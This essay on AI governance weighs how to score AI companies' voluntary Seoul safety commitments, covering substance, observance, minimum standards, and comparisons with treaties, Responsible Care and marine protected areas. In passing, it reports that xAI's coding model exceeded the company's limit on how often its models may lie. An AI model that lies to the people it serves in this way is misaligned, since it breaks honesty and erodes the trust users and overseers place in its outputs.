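Because the factors are multiplied together, a fault that lowers both substance and observance reduces a company's credit too much. If one missing document halves each score, the company keeps only a quarter of its credit. The health study *Effective coverage of antenatal care services in post war Tigray, Northern Ethiopia* runs a similar risk. It multiplies attendance by the clinics' readiness, by the share of recommended care women received, and by a score for how well staff carried it out. A clinic without test strips could lose marks for the missing strips,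 for the test it could not do, and for an incomplete examination. Sheffel and colleagues avoided this by multiplying attendance by readiness in one calculation and by quality of care in another.

Deciding in advance where each kind of fault belongs prevents most double counting.

| Fault | Where it counts |
|---|---|
| No published framework | Substance, as a zero |
| Framework published after the deadline | Observance |
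| Vague or hedged clause | Substance |
| Clause later weakened or deleted | Substance of the current text |
| Clear commitment broken | Observance |
| No public evidence either way | Neither score; widen the range for observance |

xAI's hedged limit on how often its models may lie, which its coding model exceeded, shows why the order matters. A rater who reads the limit as optional should give little credit for it under substance, and then cannot treat the release as a breach. A rater who reads it as binding can give more credit for substance but should then count the release against xAI's observance. Both readings are open to argument, but combining the harsh half of each would punish xAI for breaking a rule that the rater had already decided was not one.

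Missing evidence is harder to handle, because a company that publishes little loses credit in both SaferAI's ratings and the White House study. The loss for substance is fair, since the company has committed itself to little. The rater can avoid the loss for observance by counting undisclosed practices as unknown. With the White House scores, that would mean letting observance rise to 1 wherever the evidence was merely missing. The upper limit for the twenty signatories could then rise from 9 percent to as much as 11 percent, the figure for substance alone.

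### Reporting a range

Marsh and colleagues thought that a single figure could be enough for national and global monitoring, but that people trying to find where a service is failing should have the whole cascade. With voluntary commitments, even a general reader needs the cascade, because 11 percent alone could mean that few companies signed, that few published frameworks or that the frameworks were weak. The table shows the cascade for the twenty signatories, with illustrative results calculated using the product rule.

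| Stage | Raw SaferAI scores | Scores divided by peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Signed | 100% | 100% |
| Published a framework | 60% | 60% |
| Adjusted for substance | 11% | 21% |
| Also adjusted with White House scores | 6–9% | 11–17% |

The columns should stay separate. Merging the last row into a range of 6 to 17 percent would mix uncertainty about four companies' conduct with a choice about what deserves full credit, and more evidence could resolve only the uncertainty. The ends of each range come from setting missing scores to their lowest and highest possible values, so neither range is a confidence interval. The midpoint is no more likely than any other value, and errors in the existing scores could put the true figure outside the range.

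Anyone publishing a figure should also list the companies, weights, source dates and rule for combining scores. When new ratings come out, the rater should recalculate the earlier figure with the same criteria and ceiling before reporting a trend. Otherwise a stricter criterion, like the one SaferAI introduced, can make coverage appear to fall even though no company has changed its wording.

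## Whether thin or broken commitments should count

The calculations for the Seoul signatories give Cohere a little credit for a framework that scored 8 percent. A critic could argue that such a thin document deserves none. Cohere could answer that it deserves full credit because it signed and published as promised. Arithmetic can't settle how much a commitment should count when its text requires little or the company breaks it.

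### Four positions

The simplest position is to count every signatory in full. Anyone can check a signature, whereas every discount depends on a rater's judgement. Moving the threshold alone changed coverage of the twenty Seoul signatories from 55 percent to zero. A signature also gives outsiders a promise to cite.

Partial credit suits commitments that differ by degree. A company that has committed to a third of a standard's practices has done more than one that has committed to none, and less than one that has committed to all of them. A rule that puts any two of these companies in the same class discards information the rater has.

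A minimum standard gives weak commitments no credit. The best argument for it is that some safeguards work only when they are complete. A company that protects its model weights against hackers but not against its own staff may still lose them, so giving it half credit would be misleading. Publishing the minimum also lets readers know exactly what "covered" means.

The fourth position is to report each step separately instead of combining them into one figure, so nobody has to decide how much observance makes up for a lack of substance. A legislator considering compulsory publication can look up how many companies have already published, and an insurer can check whether companies do what they wrote. The drawback is that people like to quote one number, and if the rater does not choose it, a government press office may pick the number of signatures.

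### Promises that rule nothing out

On 10 February 2025, the day the Seoul frameworks were due, Tyler Johnston, who had built a public tracker of them, asked whether documents with broad disclaimers fulfilled the commitment at all. He cited Meta's promise of security only as far as "commercially practicable", which he took to mean when it suited the company. He also cited Google's statement that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on what other developers did. Johnston found no exception in the Seoul text for either case. Meta had nevertheless presented its framework as "in line with the commitment we made" in Seoul, according to a copy of its announcement on ConductAtlas, a site that monitors company policies.

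The case for excluding such promises is that a promise constrains a company only if it rules out something the company might otherwise do. A rater can test this by trying to describe a plausible breach. For Alder, the invented company with the strict framework, a breach would be releasing a model after the outside team had broken its safeguards. Birch promised only to "consider appropriate mitigations", so it could briefly consider the question, decide that none were appropriate and release the model without breaking its promise. Stelling and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in real frameworks.

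Johnston's objection is stronger against single clauses than against whole frameworks. The Meta document with the "commercially practicable" clause also committed the company to stop developing any model that reached its critical tier, and a breach of that commitment would be easy to describe. A rater can give the security clause almost no credit and still credit the commitment to stop development. Johnston saw some value in companies stating their intentions publicly, partly because lawmakers might later build on those statements, but he wanted companies to label them as non-binding.

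### What a signature gives critics

Sixty British parliamentarians objected to Google's late model card, and they could accuse the company of breaking a commitment because it had signed one in Seoul. If Google had not signed, they could only have called the release unwise.

A company that publishes a safety framework gives critics much more evidence to use, and so exposes itself to criticism that a company with no policy would avoid. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, the article *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* charged that the company might have abandoned one of its earliest promises, citing Anthropic's own documents, including a marked-up copy of its policy that showed the changes.

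Employees can use a framework in the same way. An engineer who thinks a release is premature can point to the company's own rule, which is easier than asking managers to trust one person's judgement. Legislators benefit too, since California now requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish.

These are good reasons for governments to collect signatures and for companies to publish, but weaker reasons for counting every signatory as covered. Mistral AI's signature lets critics ask where the company's framework is, but until Mistral publishes one, nobody can tell which risks it has promised to limit. The signature might help produce coverage later, and a rater can record it as a signature without adding it to adjusted coverage.

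### High compliance with easy promises

A company that keeps all its promises may be reliable, or it may have promised only what was easy. Political scientists debated the same question about treaties. In the early 1990s several scholars observed that states mostly kept their agreements even though hardly anyone enforced them. They blamed violations on ambiguous wording, limited capacity and changing circumstances, and recommended help and transparency over punishment.

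Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, replied that states choose which treaties to sign and tend to avoid those they would break. They gave the analogy of a school board member who counts the mistakes at orchestra concerts in two districts. One district has cut rehearsals by 75 percent, but its orchestras make no more mistakes than the other's. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, without checking whether the orchestras that rehearsed less had switched to easier music.

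For treaties, the equivalent of musical difficulty is depth, which Downs and his co-authors define as how far an agreement requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. By this standard, several famous treaties were shallow. The SALT II arms agreement allowed the United States and the Soviet Union to increase their nuclear weapons by 50 to 70 percent, which was consistent with both countries' plans. Most of the cuts in ozone-destroying gases came before countries ratified the Montreal Protocol. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was much more ambitious, and American, Italian and Japanese warships exceeded its limits.

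A simple model of a trade agreement shows why enforcement matters more in deeper agreements. Two countries start with tariffs of 100 percent and agree to cut them, and each can punish cheating by raising its tariffs again. As the agreed cut grows, the gain from cheating rises faster than the gain from cooperating. A threat of two periods of higher tariffs is enough to sustain a 5 percent cut, but even a threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent.

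Downs and colleagues chose their cases to rebut a sweeping claim and say the cases are not typical. They also describe a deep commitment that succeeded. For over twenty years, oil tankers far exceeded the legal limits on discharging oil at sea. From 1978, new rules required them to carry separate ballast tanks, and almost all complied. Ports could detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, which would cost its operator about $20,000 a day. The Seoul text has no comparable penalty, so one would expect its signatories either to promise little or to break some of their promises.

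Multiplying observance by substance partly corrects this problem, because a company with a thin framework gets little credit for following it. But a substantive commitment isn't necessarily a deep one. Amazon scored 74 percent for describing its security measures in detail, but it has a large cloud computing business and probably had most of those measures before Seoul. Committing to keep them is still useful, since competition might later lead the company to economise, but it doesn't show that signing changed anything.

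### Two companies with the same score

Suppose Dogwood, another invented company, has a framework with a substance score of 0.5 and keeps 60 percent of its commitments. A second company, Elm, scores 0.3 for substance but keeps every commitment. Multiplying substance by the share of commitments kept gives both companies 0.30. If the standard has 20 equally important practices, both carry out six, but Dogwood promised ten and Elm promised six.

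The two are equivalent for someone counting the practices in place, but not for someone who has to rely on a particular promise. Suppose both companies promised to test each model for dangerous abilities and to withhold any model that fails, and neither practice is much use without the other. Elm does both. If Dogwood's four broken promises are randomly distributed among its ten, the chance that it does both is 6/10 × 5/9, or one in three.

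A reader who takes both frameworks at face value will also credit Dogwood with four practices it doesn't follow, and Elm with none. However, Dogwood's critics can point to four specific failures, and the company could raise its score to 0.5 by keeping the commitments it has already made, whereas Elm would first have to promise more.

The companies' practices before signing also matter. If Elm already followed all six practices before it signed and Dogwood followed only three of its six, signing may have led Dogwood to adopt three practices and Elm none. Despite its broken promises, Dogwood would then be the better evidence that the regime works.

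Publishing substance and observance beside the score of 0.30 would let a reader tell the two companies apart.

### Whether joining changes conduct

Nobody has tested whether signing in Seoul changed what AI companies do. A useful comparison is Responsible Care, a programme that the American chemical industry's trade association created in 1989, after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation.

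Members had to adopt ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required them to reduce waste but set no amount, so each company chose its own targets, much as AI companies set their own thresholds. Members assessed their own progress every year in a report signed by the chief executive, which is more than the Seoul text requires. The association did not have outsiders verify the reports, and when researchers studied the programme, the association had never expelled a member for failing to meet the requirements.

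King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) compared members with non-members, using data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies. American law required all plants above a certain size to report their toxic emissions, so the comparison did not depend on what members chose to disclose. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with those expected for its size and branch of the industry.

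Large companies, those with well-known brands, and those with higher emissions than similar firms were more likely to be members. After 1990, members improved their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers compared each company or plant with its own record over time, but that test depends on the few that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about saying that the programme had slowed its members' improvement, but more confident that it had not made them improve faster than non-members.

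A second test compared total emissions before and after the programme began. After 1990, the annual rate of improvement, averaged across companies, rose by about 11 percentage points for non-members and about 2 points for members. The gap is smaller when individual plants are compared, but non-members' improvement still accelerated more.

Responsible Care may still have been useful. The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, and the programme might have contributed by drawing public attention to companies outside it. Members might also have reported emissions more carefully, or improved in ways that emissions data don't capture, such as preparing for accidents. But membership was not evidence of faster progress, and anyone who had used it to measure environmental performance would have given credit to many of the dirtier firms.

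The programme later changed. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative responded that a new management system had replaced the old codes and a mandatory security programme now had third-party verification. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, published by the Tuck School of Business, King writes that a federal report credited the research with a direct role in improving Responsible Care. He also argues that effective programmes need impartial checks on compliance, along with pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation. The Seoul regime is under such pressure but has few impartial checks on compliance.

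A similar study of AI would be difficult. Wang and colleagues had no measurements from before the White House commitments, no law requires every developer to report the same safety data, and too few leading developers remained outside the Seoul commitments to form a comparison group.

### When a broken promise is worse than none

A broken promise can do harm if people relied on it. Suppose a hospital buys a model from a company that has promised nothing. The hospital tests the model itself and catches 30 of every 100 dangerous faults. Now suppose it buys from a company that promises testing that would catch 60, so it skips its own tests. If the company keeps its promise, its tests catch 30 more faults per 100 than the hospital's would have. If the company never runs the tests, nobody catches any, and the hospital would have been safer with no promise.

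More generally, let b be the benefit if the company keeps its promise, k the chance that it does, and r the protection lost because other people relax. The expected effect of the promise is

kb − r

so the promise helps only if k is greater than r/b. In the hospital's case, the company has to keep its word more than half the time.

A voluntary regime can increase r by making its members look alike. King and Lenox describe an industry standard without checks as a possible smoke screen. Without the standard, each company would respond to public pressure in its own way, and outsiders could learn from the differences. Once every company can point to the same membership, the careless ones are harder to identify. When the Midas Project released its results for the Seoul signatories, it similarly warned about companies that gain a reputation from safety promises without following through.

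The smoke screen works only while outsiders cannot see what members do. If a watchdog reports that a company skipped its tests, the hospital can start testing again and critics can cite the broken promise, which will have done little harm to anyone's safety. California's lawsuit against OpenAI rests partly on an allegation that the company falsely reassured the public.

No one has measured r for AI commitments. The largest possible loss would occur if a government decided not to pass a law because companies had already signed, but California, New York and Illinois all passed laws after Seoul. False reassurance is therefore a plausible danger, but there is little direct evidence of it so far.

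A discount factor cannot fall below 0, so it cannot represent a commitment that does net harm. It probably doesn't need to, because the harm comes from people believing they are covered, and a score of 0 corrects that belief if they see it. Counting every signatory in full would reinforce that belief.

### A minimum standard for marine protected areas

Ocean conservation already has a working minimum standard. In 2022 governments agreed to protect at least 30 percent of the ocean by 2030. The official database counts the areas that governments report, regardless of what activities they allow. Mongabay's *10% of the ocean is protected now, just 20% more to go* (2026) reports that the total passed 10 percent in April 2026. But as of March only about 3.3 percent of the ocean was fully or highly protected, which in practice allows little or no fishing and no mining. Together for the Ocean's *The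 Ocean Protection Gap Report 2026* (2026) puts that figure at 3.5 percent.

Both of these lower figures depend on a standard called The MPA Guide. An assessor first checks whether an area's rules are actually in force, then examines seven kinds of activity, such as fishing, mining and dredging. The most harmful activity limits the rating, so an area with mining is rated incompatible with conservation however well its managers control everything else. SaferAI's weighted average has no such rule. Assessors consider both the rules and what people actually do in an area, so the standard covers some observance as well as substance.

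*Ocean protection quality is lagging behind quantity* (Pike, MacCarthy and colleagues, 2024) applied the guide to the 100 largest marine protected areas, which then made up nearly 90 percent of the official total. The table shows how their share of the ocean changes as the standard rises.

| What counts | Share of the ocean |
|---|---|
| Every reported area | 7.3% |
| Only areas with rules in force | 5.4% |
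| Also no activity incompatible with conservation | 2.7% |
| Only fully or highly protected areas | 2.6% |

Pike and colleagues recommend that areas that have no rules in force or are incompatible with conservation should not count towards the target. The last two rows are almost equal because very few of the large areas have light protection, so setting the minimum just above or just below that group barely changes the total. SaferAI's scores have no such gap around 20 percent, so a minimum set there would be far more arbitrary.

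Marine scientists also have better evidence for where to set a minimum. Studies have found more and larger fish in fully and highly protected areas, while areas that allow moderate or heavy fishing do little better than unprotected water. Nobody has comparable evidence that AI frameworks above a certain score prevent harm. A minimum for frameworks would have to be based on what the companies promised in Seoul, or on a basic test such as whether a rater can describe a plausible breach.

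Even in this more mature field, evidence of observance is scarce. IUCN, the international conservation union, reports that in 2024 only 1.3 percent of the ocean lay in protected areas whose management effectiveness had been assessed and reported. Governments can also weaken protection without changing the official total. The United States has decided to allow commercial fishing in four large Pacific reserves. According to Mongabay, if the decisions survive in court, they could lower the highly protected figure by 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points, while the reserves stay on the official list.

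The lower figure has not replaced the official one. MPAtlas' *Global MPA map*, a public database of assessments, shows the two side by side. The comparison covers only marine protected areas because MPAtlas has not yet assessed the other conserved areas in the official 10 percent. A dashboard from Together for the Ocean separately lists the area that governments have designated, the area with strong protection and the number of countries that have ratified the High Seas Treaty. Reporting the figures separately is close to the fourth position, and readers can still see that two thirds of the reported area falls short.

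### What each rule rewards

If companies care about their scores, the choice of rule also affects what they do. The table shows how much credit a company would gain or lose under three rules, assuming it follows its framework perfectly.

| What the company does | Every signatory counts | Partial credit | Minimum of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs but publishes nothing | +100 | 0 | 0 |
| Then publishes a framework that scores 10% | 0 | +10 | 0 |
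| Raises its score from 18% to 20% | 0 | +2 | +100 |
| Cuts its score from 34% to 20% | 0 | −14 | 0 |

If every signatory counts, a company gets all its credit on the day it signs. Companies whose conduct would not otherwise earn credit gain the most from this, which may be why heavier polluters tended to join Responsible Care. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) lists this problem, known as adverse selection, among the main challenges for self-regulation.

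A minimum gives a company with a weak framework no reason to publish it. Critics will read the document, and an enforcer may hold the company to it. If a score of 10 percent earns no credit, the company may prefer to stay silent. Its silence would be a loss, since a weak public framework can improve and rivals may copy its better parts. *AI companies' commitments* similarly argues for giving credit because companies that announce a good practice, and show that they follow it, can prompt others to adopt it. A minimum also gives companies well above it no reason to keep their scores up.

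Partial credit rewards each improvement, but only slightly. It also gives companies no benefit for deleting commitments they break. If Dogwood deletes the four commitments it fails to honor, its substance falls to 0.3 and its observance rises to 1, so its score stays at 0.30. Its score would rise if it honored them instead. Under a rule that required observance of at least 80 percent, deleting them would turn a fail into a pass.

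Governments also respond to how signatories are counted. A minister who wants a long list can get one by making the text easier to sign. Downs and colleagues suggest that a small group that accepts deep commitments and excludes states likely to break them may sometimes work better, but they admit they don't know how often states have to choose between depth and breadth. A headline count of signatories makes that choice look easy because it measures only breadth.

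No one has shown that AI companies write their frameworks with a coverage figure in mind, and SaferAI's overall scores barely moved between July 2025 and March 2026. Still, a low minimum with partial credit above it seems safest. It gives no credit for an empty signature but some for a weak framework that rules out at least one thing the company might do.

### Mistral AI, Samsung, xAI and Anthropic

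The next table applies the four positions to four signatories. The partial-credit figures use SaferAI's March 2026 scores and set observance to 1, so they describe the frameworks of late 2025.

| Company | Every signatory counts | Partial credit | Minimum of 20% | Steps reported separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral AI | 100% | 0% | 0% | Signed; no published framework |
| Samsung | 100% | 0% | 0% | Signed; published a framework only for AI on its devices |
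| xAI | 100% | 16% | 0% | Signed; published late; heavily hedged text; disputed breach |
| Anthropic | 100% | 34% | 100% | Signed; published; top-scoring text, with its pause promise later weakened |
| Coverage of the four | 100% | 13% | 25% | |

Mistral AI has published no framework, so only the first position gives it any credit. Samsung published a document, but it was the wrong one, so it gets the same scores. Only separate reporting shows the difference between the two companies.

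xAI is where partial credit and a minimum disagree most clearly. A minimum of 15 percent would count it in full, and one of 20 percent would exclude it, without a word of its framework changing. The plausible-breach test does not give a clean answer either, because raters can read xAI's limit on how often its models may lie as binding or optional. A rater who gives that limit no credit can still look for firmer commitments elsewhere in the document.

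Anthropic passes a minimum of 20 or even 30 percent on its 2025 text. A rater could instead base the minimum on the strongest promise in the Seoul commitments, which is not to develop or deploy a model whose risks stay too high. Each company's framework would have to repeat that promise without conditions about competitors. Anthropic's current policy would then fail, and coverage of the four companies would fall to zero. Under partial credit, losing the promise entirely would lower Anthropic's score by at most 3.3 points, which is too small a penalty. But excluding Anthropic would give it the same score as Mistral AI, although Anthropic still publishes a detailed policy. A separate note that Anthropic made its pause promise conditional in February 2026 is more informative than either score.
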